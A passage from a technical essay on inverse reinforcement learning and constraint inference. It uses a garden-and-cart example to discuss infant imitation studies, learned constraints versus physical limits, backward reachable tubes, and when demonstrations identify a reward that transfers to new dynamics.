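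The rule also works only if the gardener considered crossing. If she never did, her detour is no better evidence of whether she values the flowers than it would be if the wheels sank.

### Misjudging the cart

An observer can overestimate or underestimate what the cart can do. If the cart's wheels sink in soil but the observer thinks they don't, the observer will apply the ratio of 55 to a detour that the cart had to make, and a legged learner will walk round flowers that nobody was protecting.

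Now suppose the cart can cross but the observer thinks it can't. If the observer gave the penalty a 10% probability before seeing the detour, it will still give it 10% afterward, when it should give it 86%. The learner may then trample a bed that the gardener was deliberately avoiding.

Some methods in earlier sections commit the designer to one of these views. Li and colleagues' method treats a shortcut missing from the demonstrations as one the demonstrator couldn't take. Methods that compare the demonstrator with the learner's own attempts instead treat every route open to the learner as one the demonstrator passed up.

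A designer who isn't sure can put a probability q on the cart being able to cross. If q doesn't depend on what the gardener wants, the ratio becomes

[0.998q + (1 − q)] / [0.018q + (1 − q)].

| Probability that the cart can cross | Ratio in favour of the penalty | Belief in the penalty, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 66% |
| 0.9 | 8.6 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 36 | 97% |
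| 1 | 55 | 98% |

A one-in-ten chance that the cart can't cross makes the detour much weaker evidence that the gardener minds about the flowers. More recordings of the same detour hardly help. With q at 0.9, a second detour raises the ratio from 8.6 to 9.9, and no number of detours can raise it above 10. Repeated detours could also mean that the gardener doesn't mind about the flowers but the cart can't cross, and the recordings can't rule that out.

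A recording of the cart crossing bare soil somewhere else would help much more. It wouldn't be direct evidence about flowers, but it would bring q close to 1, and two detours would then give a ratio of about 3,000. A designer with limited time should therefore find out what the demonstrator can do before collecting more demonstrations.

### Infants, a lamp and a blanket

Psychologists have tested whether infants allow for a demonstrator's abilities in this way. In a 2002 experiment by György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király, 14-month-old infants watched an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. The adult's hands were free in one group, while in the other she pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands. The infants got to play with the lamp a week later. Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues report in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants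 Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (2017) that 69% of the hands-free group touched the lamp with their heads, compared with 21% of the blanket group. All 27 infants also used their hands.

The garden calculation would predict this. An adult with free hands could have used them, so her choice to use her head suggests that the head matters. An adult holding a blanket could not use her hands, but the infants could use theirs, which was easier. Gergely proposes that one-year-olds relate an action to its goal and to the constraints of the situation, and can do so without thinking about what is in the adult's mind.

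Paulus and colleagues, who included Bekkering, later proposed a simpler explanation, which is that infants more readily copy movements that match their own. Infants put their hands on the table for balance when they lean forward to touch the lamp. The adult with free hands had done the same, while the adult in the blanket had not. In one test by Paulus and colleagues, the adult rested each hand on a ball on the table, so her hands were occupied but her posture still matched. Infants copied her more often than they copied adults whose hands were off the table. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) reply in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* that other explanations fit these results too.

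Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suspected that the blanket simply distracted the infants. They repeated the two original conditions and added two more, with 58 infants in all. In one new condition, the adult wore the blanket throughout a five-minute warm-up so the infants could get used to it. In the other, her hands were free but red smiley faces were on either side of her.

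| Experiment | Condition | Infants who used their heads |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 experiment | Hands free | 69% |
| 2002 experiment | Hands holding blanket | 21% |
| Beisert and colleagues | Hands free | 10 of 14 |
| Beisert and colleagues | Hands holding blanket | 4 of 14 |
| Beisert and colleagues | Hands holding familiar blanket | 11 of 15 |
| Beisert and colleagues | Hands free, with smiley faces | 8 of 15 |
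| Heimann and colleagues | Hands visible | 12 of 26 |
| Heimann and colleagues | Hands covered | 17 of 37 |

The result with the familiar blanket is the hardest to reconcile with the original explanation. The infants had watched the adult manage without her hands for several minutes, even kicking a ball instead of throwing it, so they had more reason than before to conclude that she couldn't use them. Yet they copied her as often as infants copied an adult whose hands were free. The result with the smiley faces was less clear, since it did not differ significantly from either of the original conditions.

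Heimann and colleagues found no difference in copying between visible and covered hands. Their experimenters did not pretend to be cold, so the infants may have missed the reason for the blanket. Heimann and colleagues also describe a later replication that did find a difference, with 65% copying in one condition and 24% in the other. The original result therefore seems to hold under some conditions, but it is weak evidence that infants reason about what the adult could have done. The garden calculation is valid whether or not infants reason this way.

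Children can also copy too much. In 2005, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten reported that children copied needless steps in a demonstration, while chimpanzees skipped them. The children's copying can be reasonable, because a step that an adult could easily have left out may have a purpose that the child can't see. Similarly, a legged learner that follows the cart round the bed takes four extra moves in case the detour has a purpose.

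But copying a step doesn't show that a child has reasoned about its purpose. *What’s Special about Human Imitation?* distinguishes responses guided by what an observer can see, such as movements and results, from responses guided by intentions or causes the observer has to infer. A child who copies a needless step could be responding in either way.

### Inferring limits from what the demonstrator avoided

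Inverse constraint learning uses the same reasoning to find unspoken constraints. The designer supplies a reward, and a program looks for constraints that would explain why the demonstrator passed up some of it. An early example, *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018), does this for constraints that hold across several tasks. The designer usually has to supply the reward because, as *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. In the garden, the detour has a probability of 0.998 under a penalty of 10 and 1 under an outright ban, so a few recordings can hardly distinguish the two.

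Scobee and Sastry apply the maximum-entropy rule to a model of what the demonstrator could do. Banning a state rules out every route through it, which makes the remaining routes more probable. The program searches for the ban that rules out the routes with the highest total probability but none that the demonstrator took. In the garden, banning the bed raises the probability of the detour from 0.018 to 1.

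If the program could ban anything, it would ban everything the demonstrator didn't do. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which builds on this method, describes how Scobee and Sastry avoid searching every combination of bans by starting with none and adding one at a time. Each ban covers a single state, action or feature, and the program stops when another ban would barely improve the match with the recordings.

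The method was tested on a nine-by-nine grid where the agent had to travel from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. With 100 demonstrations, it found some of the true constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Hardly any agent would have made that move even without the ban, so its absence from the demonstrations was no surprise. The method can find a constraint only if it kept the demonstrator from doing better.

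In a second test, Scobee and Sastry first inferred a reward from recordings of people crossing an empty space. These recordings showed that people could and would walk straight across when nothing was in the way. Sixteen volunteers then walked round an obstacle placed in the same space. The program correctly inferred that there was an obstacle in the middle, although it also banned three squares outside it. A designer who has only the cart's detour cannot make this comparison between behaviour with and without an obstacle.

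The method also requires every demonstration to stay within the limit. If the cart clipped the bed in one recording, the program could no longer ban that square.

### Bans and physical limits look alike

Scobee and Sastry use "constraint" for anything "infeasible or prohibited". In their example, a general model of cars allows speeds up to 500 kilometres per hour and accelerations up to 12 metres per second squared. A particular car might never exceed 100 kilometres per hour because of a speed limit, and never accelerate at more than 4 metres per second squared because of its engine. Their program would treat both limits as constraints on that car.

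This is reasonable for predicting what the same car will do next. But a learner with a stronger engine should keep to the speed limit and ignore the limit on acceleration, and the inferred constraints don't distinguish a limit the driver chose to obey from one the engine imposed.

In *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021) adapt the method to continuous movement and propose using it to find physical limits. They suggest that it could help locate the joint problems behind a patient's low-back pain. If a patient lifts boxes without bending, the program might infer a limit on how far the spine can bend. That limit would be useful to a doctor, but a robot learning to lift boxes from the same recordings would not need to follow it.

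The designer's starting model determines whether the method makes this mistake in the garden. If the model lets the cart cross soil but the real wheels sink, the program will infer a ban on crossing the bed, because a ban would account for the detour. If the model includes the sinking wheels, the detour is already the best available route, so the program won't infer a ban. The gardener may still object to a legged learner walking through the bed.

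### Learning from several tasks

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, aim to forbid "highly rewarding behavior that the expert could have taken but chose not to". They repeat three steps:

1. Given the current guess at the constraint, the program trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible without violating the constraint more than the demonstrator does.
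2. It looks for a new constraint that the trained policies violate as much as possible compared with the demonstrator.
3. It returns to the first step with the new constraint.

Unlike state matching, this only requires the learner's violations to be no worse than the demonstrator's. Where no constraint applies, the learner can leave the demonstrated route to earn more reward. Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, one of the resulting policies earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator and violates the true constraint at most slightly more than the demonstrator does. The proof assumes that the true constraint is among those the program considers and that the dynamics stay the same.

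If the program has recordings of only one task, it may still forbid every state the demonstrator didn't visit. Kim and colleagues therefore use several tasks that have different rewards but share a constraint and dynamics. They tested this with a simulated ant in a maze whose walls it could walk through for a penalty. The demonstrator went round the walls, and the program had to infer where the walls were. A constraint learned from one task included false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training ten separate constraints and combining them afterwards didn't work either. When the program learned one constraint from all ten tasks together, it recovered roughly the right maze.

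This test was designed so that the ant could walk through every wall, which means each detour was a choice. The gardener's cart may not have been able to cross the flowers, but recordings of several errands might show whether it could. If the cart crosses bare soil on the way to the compost heap but never crosses flowers, soft ground isn't the reason it avoids them. If it avoids all soil on every errand, its wheels probably can't handle soft ground.

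Even with many tasks, the recordings may not determine the whole constraint. Kim and colleagues show that determining it for every state-action pair would take one distinct optimal policy per pair, each giving up some reward to respect the constraint. A garden with nine squares and four moves per square would require 36. They consider this too demanding, but note that a learner can be safe without knowing the whole constraint if its reward leads it only to certain states. This is less reassuring when the learner has new abilities, because its reward may lead it to states the demonstrator was never tempted to visit.

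### States from which failure is inevitable

A demonstrator may also avoid a place because going there would lead to failure. For example, the cart might be able to drive onto a narrow plank across a ditch but would then tip over. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that inverse constraint learning does not distinguish such places from the failures themselves.

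They distinguish two sets of states. The *failure set*, F, contains the states in which something has already gone wrong, such as a car touching a tree. The *backward reachable tube*, BRT(F), contains the states from which failure is inevitable. A car travelling fast one metre from a tree is in the tube, because no steering or braking can prevent the crash. Formally, a state is outside the tube if some way of controlling the car keeps it out of F forever, even under the worst possible disturbance from things like wind. The failure set is part of the tube, since a car that has hit the tree can no longer avoid hitting it.

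F depends only on where the trees are. The tube also depends on how well the car can brake and turn.

Qadri and colleagues' Lemma 4.1 concerns a demonstrator that wants to perform as well as possible without ever entering F. The lemma states that it would have exactly the same best policies if its rule were never to enter BRT(F). The proof has two steps:

- A policy that never enters F can never enter the tube either, because from there it would be bound to end up in F.
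- A policy that never enters the tube never enters F, because F is inside the tube.

The two rules therefore permit the same policies, and the same policies are best under both. We can't tell from perfect recordings of safe driving whether the driver was avoiding trees or avoiding every position from which she would hit one.

Theorem 4.2 states which of the two sets the program finds. It begins with no constraint and trains a policy that earns reward but also acts somewhat randomly. Since nothing is forbidden, this policy visits every state at least occasionally. The program then trains a classifier to distinguish the policy's states from the demonstrator's. The best possible classifier gives each state the score

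c(s) = log [ρ(s) / ρᴱ(s)],

where ρ is the policy's occupancy and ρᴱ is the demonstrator's. Inside the tube, ρᴱ is zero and the score is infinite. Outside it, the theorem's demonstrator also acts somewhat randomly and visits every state now and then, so the score is finite. The states with an infinite score, which the program forbids, are therefore exactly those in the tube.

Real demonstrators rarely visit every safe state. Qadri and colleagues note that assuming that they do is more plausible when many tasks are combined, as long as the tasks have the same states, dynamics and constraint.

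The theorem also assumes that the program's first policy can reach every state. If the cart's wheels sink, no policy for the cart enters the flower bed, so both occupancies are zero there and the score is undefined. If the program used a legged body for its first policy instead, the same recording would give an infinite score, and the program would ban the bed.

### An agile car and a sluggish one

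Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car that had to drive past a round obstacle with a radius of 1. The state consisted of the car's position and heading. The car moved forward at a speed of 0.6 unless the controls changed this, and a disturbance could push it at up to 0.6 along each axis.

The agile car could add or subtract up to 1.5 from its speed and turn at up to 1.5. The sluggish car was limited to 0.7 for both. At full reverse, the agile car could therefore back away from the obstacle at 0.9, fast enough to overcome even a diagonal push, while the sluggish car could back away at only 0.1.

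For each version, Qadri and colleagues collected about 200 demonstrations with different starting points and goals, and ran Kim and colleagues' method on them. They also calculated each car's true tube with a standard numerical solver, which used the obstacle's location. The agile car's tube was close to the obstacle, while the sluggish car's was larger. The learned constraints resembled these tubes but didn't match them perfectly, which Qadri and colleagues attribute to states that the demonstrations hardly covered.

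They suggest that researchers had overlooked the difference because many earlier experiments used agile robots. If a robot can stop or turn almost instantly, failure isn't inevitable until just before it happens, so the tube and the failure set are nearly the same.

The experiment supports the theorem for one simple system with three numbers in its state. Qadri and colleagues then analyze mathematically what happens when a different car uses the learned constraint, but they do not test this in an experiment.

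### Giving the limit to a learner with a different body

Braking shows why the difference matters. Suppose three robots approach a wall at two metres per second. A robot that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v needs a distance of v² / (2a) to stop.

| Robot | Braking, in metres per second squared | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| More agile learner | 4 | 0.5 metres |
| Demonstrator | 2 | 1 metre |
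| Clumsier learner | 0.5 | 4 metres |

At this speed, the demonstrator never comes within a metre of the wall, so a perfect program would learn to forbid those states. The more agile learner would then have to stay a metre away, even though it could safely go half a metre closer. Qadri and colleagues prove the general result that a learner more agile than the demonstrator will avoid more states than it needs to. It might lose a shortcut, such as a gap between two trees that only the learner could drive through safely.

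The clumsier learner faces a more serious problem if it only checks one state at a time against the constraint. At three metres from the wall it is outside the forbidden region, so it passes the check and can carry on at two metres per second. But it needs four metres to stop, so it will hit the wall.

The learner can avoid this by planning ahead. If it treats the demonstrator's forbidden region as something it must never enter and works out its own braking, it will start to brake four metres away. Qadri and colleagues analyse this case and find that the learner stays safe. It may be more cautious than necessary if the demonstrator wasn't fully agile, and sometimes no policy can satisfy the inherited constraint. The danger comes from using the learned region as a list of places to avoid without allowing for the learner's own dynamics.

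These results also complicate the question of whether the demonstrator could have taken a shortcut. The cart could have started across the plank but couldn't have finished, so its detour was a choice made for a reason that applies only to the cart. An observer who asks only whether the cart could drive onto the plank will conclude that the gardener objects to planks. The detour is evidence about what the gardener wants only if the cart could have crossed safely.

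Qadri and colleagues compare the tube to a value function, which gives the total reward an agent can expect from a state. Both are convenient for an agent with the same dynamics but hard to transfer to one with different dynamics. Reward shaping causes a similar problem for an inferred reward. One possible remedy is to learn the constraint from features that don't depend on the demonstrator's dynamics. In the braking example, whether a robot has touched the wall would be such a feature, but how close it will go at a given speed would not.

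They also suggest collecting demonstrations from several systems with different dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. For the three robots approaching the wall, the forbidden region would extend half a metre from the wall, the distance learned from the most agile robot. Adding a robot that could stop almost instantly would shrink the region nearly to the wall.

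In the garden, the second demonstrator could be the gardener on foot. If she walks across bare soil but goes around the flowers, sinking wheels no longer explain why she avoids the bed. She would have to avoid the flowers in every recording, though, because a method that forbids only what every demonstrator avoided would let the learner enter any part of the bed where she had stepped even once.

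## Whether demonstrations determine a reward that holds under new dynamics

If the gardener had recorded the cart a million times instead of once, a designer would know almost exactly how it behaves in every square it visits, but still wouldn't know the reward. A reward is *identifiable* if enough demonstrations would determine it. Demonstrations under one set of dynamics don't determine the reward unless the designer also restricts the kinds of reward to consider, as AIRL does with its state-only rewards. This matters for a learner with a different body only if its own best policy depends on the part of the reward that the demonstrations leave undetermined.

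### What one set of dynamics leaves open

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much stays open for a maximum-entropy demonstrator. Suppose an observer knows its policy π perfectly. Pick any number v(s) for each state. The reward

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

then makes π the best policy, and v(s) is the total that the demonstrator can expect from s. (The formula measures reward in units that depend on how randomly the demonstrator acts.) Every reward that explains the policy has this form. Setting every v(s) to zero gives log π(a | s), the reward that AIRL's f settles on.

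The garden has nine squares and four moves, so a reward for each square and move consists of 36 numbers. The four probabilities in each square add up to one, so the policy supplies only three independent numbers per square, or 27 in all. That leaves nine numbers undetermined, one for each square. One of the nine corresponds to adding the same constant to every reward, which never changes a choice. The other eight don't affect the cart's choices either, but they change the reward in ways that depend on the cart's dynamics through P. Under a learner's dynamics, those changes can alter which policy is best, as the examples of reward shaping showed.

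Cao, Cohen and Szpruch trace the problem to the fact that a choice reflects both the immediate reward and the value of where the action leads. For example, suppose a demonstrator at a junction turns right, towards X, 73% of the time and left, towards Y, the rest of the time. The logarithm of the odds is 1, and it has two parts:

1 = [r(right) − r(left)] + γ[v(X) − v(Y)].

The demonstrator may like turning right, or it may want to get to X. Watching it turn right more often won't separate the two.

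### How a second set of dynamics helps

Suppose someone swaps the roads, so that right leads to Y and left to X, and nothing after X or Y changes. The second bracket changes sign. If the demonstrator still turns right 73% of the time, it likes the turn itself. If it turns right 27% of the time, it wants X. If it turns each way equally often, each bracket equalled a half before the swap.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove more generally that an observer can determine a reward up to a constant from the policies of two demonstrators who share that reward but have sufficiently different dynamics. The formula above gives one expression for the reward from each demonstrator, and the two expressions must agree for every state and action. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in terms of shaping. The observer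 cannot identify the reward if one shaping term under the first dynamics and another under the second can turn the true reward into the same false one.

That condition is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with an equivalent test on a matrix. The matrix has a row for each state-action pair and two columns for each state, one per demonstrator. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix's rank (its number of linearly independent columns) is one less than its total number of columns. In the garden, the matrix has 18 columns, so its rank must be 17.

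Two demonstrators can differ in exactly the way that interests the designer and still fail this test. If the gardener has two carts that move identically, except that the first cannot enter the flower bed from outside, only five of the 36 combinations of square and move have different results. The rank is then 14, which leaves four numbers undetermined instead of one.

The demonstrators can also differ in patience. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which the behavior of two demonstrators with different discount factors identifies the reward, even if the dynamics are the same. The same condition allows a single demonstrator's behavior to identify a reward that doesn't depend on actions.

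A deadline can have a similar effect, because a demonstrator with less time left has less future to plan for. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch assume that the observer knows the reward for the final state and the demonstrator's policy at every remaining time. With deterministic dynamics, a deadline of d + 1 steps then identifies the reward up to a constant if the demonstrator can wait in its starting state and reach every other state within d moves. If the cart can cross soil, it can reach any square within four moves, so five steps are enough. (It can wait at the start by pushing against the edge of the garden.) If its wheels sink, it can't reach every square, so no deadline is enough.

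### When part of the reward can stay unknown

A designer who only wants a good policy for one new learner may not need to identify the reward fully. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward compatible with two demonstrators leads to the best policy in a third environment exactly when adding a demonstrator in that environment would not narrow down the reward any further.

In the example with two carts, this covers a legged learner that moves exactly like the second cart, but not one that moves two squares at a time. One reward that fits both carts adds an extra 1 for leaving the top left corner and subtracts γ for entering it from a neighbouring square. For a cart, these two changes cancel out after discounting. The faster learner can jump from the starting square straight into the corner. Its reward table subtracts nothing for "up" from the start, because that move took the carts only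 to the next square. The learner therefore gets the extra 1 without losing γ, and could move back and forth between the two squares instead of going to the gate.

Demonstrations can't determine some parts of a reward, however many demonstrators there are. Rolland and colleagues show this for any reward that depends on an *exogenous* variable, one that changes independently of the agent's actions, such as the weather. A gardener may prefer sunny days, but the preference affects none of her choices, so her behaviour can't reveal it. This is harmless as long as the learner can't influence the variable either. But if the variable is the temperature in a greenhouse and the learner, unlike the demonstrators, can reach the thermostat, the recordings don't show what temperature the demonstrators wanted.

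Rolland and colleagues tested their conditions on a grid with changing wind. The full reward was never identifiable, and adding more than four demonstrators with different wind patterns gave no further information. Even so, the reward inferred from four produced the best policy under a wind pattern that none of them had faced. They also tested a model of a firm deciding how much to invest. The reward was not identifiable at first, because the matrix had rank 552 and identification required 799. When they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), two demonstrators determined it exactly.

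Restricting the reward to a few features therefore helps a lot if the features are right. In the garden example, a designer who lists only distance to the gate and number of moves will get a precise estimate of the reward, but it will leave out the plants.

### How different the dynamics have to be

The rank test gives a yes-or-no answer and assumes the observer knows the demonstrators' policies perfectly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the observer can infer a completely wrong reward even when a pair of environments passes the test.

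The example has two states, called rooms here, and two buttons. The demonstrator earns 1 for each step in the good room and nothing in the bad one. In one environment, the buttons do nothing and the next room is the bad one 75% of the time. In the other, the next room is the bad one 25% of the time, except that pressing button 0 in the bad room raises the chance of staying there by a small amount β. The rank test succeeds for any β above zero.

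The reversed reward, which gives −1 for each step in the good room, fits the demonstrations from the first environment perfectly, because a demonstrator whose buttons do nothing presses them at random whatever its reward. It fits those from the second almost as well. If β is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, a demonstrator in the bad room presses button 1 about 50.2% of the time under the true reward and 49.8% under the reversed one. An observer would need about 200,000 recorded presses in that room for a rate of 50.2% to be two standard errors from 50%.

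The mistake matters in a third environment, where button 1 keeps the agent in the good room and button 0 sends it to the bad one. The agent always returns from the bad room at the next step. A learner with the true reward presses button 1 in the good room 66% of the time, compared with 36% for a learner with the reversed reward.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how different two environments are by *principal angles*, which extend the angle between two lines to higher dimensions. If each possible reward is a point on a sheet of paper, one demonstrator narrows the possibilities to a line, and a demonstrator with different dynamics narrows them to another line. The true reward is where the lines cross. With limited data, each line becomes a band, and the reward could be anywhere in the overlap. The overlap is a small square when the bands cross at a right angle, but it stretches into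 a long, thin diamond when they are nearly parallel, which leaves the reward much less certain along its length.

Two bands of equal width crossing at an angle θ overlap in a diamond whose far tip is 1/sin(θ/2) half-widths from the centre. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a bound on the learner's loss that grows with the square of this distance.

| Angle between the bands | Largest error, in half-widths | Bound on the loss, compared with a right angle |
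|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1.4 | 1 |
| 30° | 3.9 | 7.5 |
| 10° | 11 | 66 |
| 1° | 115 | 6,600 |

The relevant angle is the second smallest. The smallest is always zero, because demonstrations can't determine the reward's additive constant in any environment. In the button example, the second-smallest angle shrinks as β does.

If the angle is large enough and both demonstrators are close to optimal under the inferred reward, the bound holds for any new dynamics. But it requires every policy to spend some minimum share of its time in every state, for instance because runs can start anywhere. The bound grows with the inverse square of that minimum, so if the minimum falls from a tenth to a thousandth, the bound becomes 10,000 times larger. If a cart never enters the flower bed, the minimum is zero and the theorem doesn't apply.

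Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants in their bounds tend to be large even when the conditions hold. They also find that transfer generally becomes harder as the demonstrator becomes less random, since a demonstrator that always takes its favourite action doesn't show how close the alternatives were in value.

In a second theorem, they show that a reward inferred from only one demonstrator carries over to dynamics close enough to the demonstrator's. This would suit a robot whose joints are slightly stiffer than before, but a new shortcut is rarely a small change in this sense. Their upper limit on the sine of the largest angle is γ/(1 − γ) × √(|S|/|A|) × ‖P − P′‖, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and the last term is the size of the change in dynamics. With γ at 0.9, opening a single move into the flower bed gives a limit of 19. A sine can't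 exceed 1 anyway, so the formula can't establish that the two garden environments are close.

In one experiment, two demonstrators crossed a windy grid, one with a north wind and the other with an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments differ more, and the inferred reward then transferred better to a grid with a south wind and to a windless grid where the controls had different effects. More demonstrations also improved transfer, and the experiment used up to a million per demonstrator.

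### Choosing where to watch the demonstrator

Changing the environment is usually easier than collecting demonstrations. A robotics laboratory can alter an object's weight or a table's friction, but it needs a skilled operator for every recording. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) therefore let the program choose which of several environments the demonstrator should work in next.

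Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the program is given the demonstrator's degree of randomness. For each environment, they calculate how strongly the demonstrator's best policy would respond to a small change in each direction of the reward. A few recordings reveal a lot about a direction if the policy would respond strongly, but no number of recordings will help if it wouldn't respond at all. They name two sources of directions that recordings can't reveal, which are reward shaping and changes to the reward in states that the demonstrator can't reach.

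The method has two phases:

1. In the warm-up, the demonstrator works in each environment in turn. The program needs this because the value of a recording depends on the unknown reward, so it can't yet tell which environments are informative.
2. In the active phase, the program uses its current estimate of the reward to find the environment that would add the most information where it has the least. It requests a recording there, updates the estimate and repeats.

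The program then optimises the inferred reward in each environment separately. Villin and colleagues define the loss as how much worse the resulting policy does than the best policy under the true reward. They prove that, after the warm-up, the worst loss across environments in the set shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of recordings. The rate doesn't depend on the number of environments. Taking the environments in turn has a weaker guarantee, because if only one in ten is informative, nine tenths of the recordings add little.

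Their Theorem 3.7 covers an environment P outside the set. The loss there is at most of the order of

d⋆ d_U / (n m) + g⊥(P) B²,

leaving out logarithmic factors. The program requests m recordings in each of n rounds. The number d_U counts the directions of the reward that the environments in the set can reveal between them, and d⋆ is a related number that also allows for noise in the recordings. The first part of the loss therefore falls to about a tenth when the program collects ten times as many recordings.

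The second part is a bias that doesn't depend on n or m. The designer assumes in advance an upper limit, B, on the size of the reward's weights. The factor g⊥(P) measures how strongly the best policy in P responds to directions that no environment in the set reveals. It is zero if there are no such directions. Otherwise, the designer has to add a different environment to the set to reduce it, because better selection and more recordings don't help.

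A demonstrator who isn't quite optimal adds a third part, proportional to how much the demonstrator itself loses. More recordings don't remove that either.

### A thousand unseen environments

Villin and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. Each training set had ten environments. In a "uniform" set, a reward inferred in any one environment transferred poorly to all the others. In an "arbitrary" set, some pairs were alike and others very different. The researchers gave each method 100 recordings, then measured its worst loss over 1,000 new environments. The table shows these losses averaged over 20 runs and multiplied by 100.

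| Method | Environments it learned from | Uniform set | Arbitrary set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active selection without a warm-up | Chosen by the program | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection with a warm-up | Chosen by the program | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier selection method | Chosen by the program | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Reward inference, taking environments in turn | All ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward inference from one environment | One | 18.18 | 24.36 |
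| Behavioural cloning | One | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Ho and Ermon's method (GAIL) | One | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Robust imitation (RIME) | Several | 4.91 | 24.47 |

Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrator's actions and uses the same policy everywhere. RIME also learns a single policy, but from demonstrators in several environments. The other methods infer a reward and optimise it again in each new environment.

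Reward inference from one environment did worse than cloning on both sets, even under very favourable conditions that included perfect optimisation in the new environment. Demonstrations from one environment had left too much of the reward undetermined. This result counts seriously against the claim that a reward is more portable than a policy.

In the uniform set, using varied environments made more difference than choosing between learning a reward and learning a policy. Using all ten environments cut the loss from reward inference from 18.18 to 3.15, and RIME, which infers no reward, reached 4.91. The arbitrary set was harder. Taking its environments in turn gave a loss of 19.59, hardly better than the 20.01 from cloning in one environment. The choice of environments mattered in this set, and active selection concentrated on those that resembled many others and on the one that least resembled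 the rest.

The warm-up, which the proofs require, slightly raised the loss in both sets. Villin and colleagues suggest that active selection may pick uncovered directions early even without the warm-up.

GAIL's poor scores fit the earlier point that its discriminator ends up with no reward worth reusing. They don't show how well state matching would have done, because the experiment reused GAIL's reward in the new environments instead of training a new learner there to match the demonstrator's behaviour. The comparison also includes no method that matches only states, such as GAIfO or I2L, and cloning can't substitute for one because it repeats actions whose effects may have changed.

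These environments are also far simpler than a robot's. Every state could be listed, and the program was given the exact dynamics and the demonstrator's degree of randomness. It learned a separate reward for each combination of state and action, so what it learned about one state didn't carry over to similar ones. A method with well-chosen features might need much less variety.

### Mazes without a solution

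Villin and colleagues also used 100 random mazes of 49 squares each, in which the demonstrator could earn rewards by waiting at any of three goals. Without a warm-up, active selection needed 20 recordings to match the loss that taking the mazes in turn reached with 100. With a warm-up, it caught up after about 60.

The program often requested recordings in mazes where walls cut off all three goals. These were informative because the demonstrator, with no goal in reach, wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the ordinary squares. In a solvable maze, a preference for a square is hard to distinguish from a wish to reach a goal through it.

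The same trick might help in the garden if the cart can cross soil. The gardener could lock the gate and make it clear that the cart can't reach it. If the cart then roamed everywhere except the flower bed, route length could no longer explain why it stayed out. But this works only if the demonstrator keeps moving when it has nothing to gain. A real gardener would probably park the cart and go inside, which would show little about how much the gardener values the flowers.

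### One source and one target

Often a designer has recordings from only one environment and knows which new environment the learner will face. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. In its example, drivers are recorded on a closed test track, and the learned policy is then used on city streets. The program has recordings of the demonstrator in the source environment (the track), but in the target environment (the streets) it has only records of what follows each action, without rewards.

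The simple approach is to estimate the reward from the source environment, then treat it as known when solving the target environment. Any error in the estimate carries over to the target's reward. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together. Near the correct solution, a small error in the source equation has almost no effect on the target's values, because its first-order effect cancels out. They bound the error in these values when data is finite, and how much worse the resulting policy is than the best one. A test in a sepsis treatment simulator supported this comparison of the two approaches.

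Demonstrations in one environment still can't identify the reward, so Hao and colleagues fix the undetermined part by assumption. The designer chooses a reference way of acting and specifies its average immediate reward in each state. The guarantee then applies to the reward that satisfies this assumption. For example, the designer could declare that waiting earns zero in every state. In the garden, this would mean assuming that a learner waiting among the flowers does no harm, which is one of the things the designer wanted to find out.

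The guarantee for the joint method also requires the source data to cover the places the best target policy visits. For each state and action, Hao and colleagues divide the share of time this policy spends there by the share of the source data recorded there. The largest ratio has to be finite, and the guarantee weakens as it grows. If the policy spends a tenth of its time in the flower bed and one in a thousand source records comes from there, the ratio is 100. If the source data never includes the bed, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds.

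The theorem therefore covers a learner that does familiar things in a different order or with different consequences, but not one whose best route leaves the demonstrated region. For an agent with extra abilities, that may be the most interesting route.

### Places the demonstrator could not reach

How much the recordings reveal about a shortcut depends on which states it passes through. A robot arm that follows the demonstrator's path at twice the speed passes through states that the recordings cover well. The main risk is that the program tied the reward to actions rather than states, as with the learner that jumped into the corner. A reward that depends only on states would avoid that problem, if the demonstrator's reward doesn't depend on actions.

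In Li and colleagues' grid, the learner's diagonal path crosses squares that the demonstrator could have entered but had little reason to. A demonstrator that acts partly at random will occasionally enter them, so evidence about those squares will build up, though slowly.

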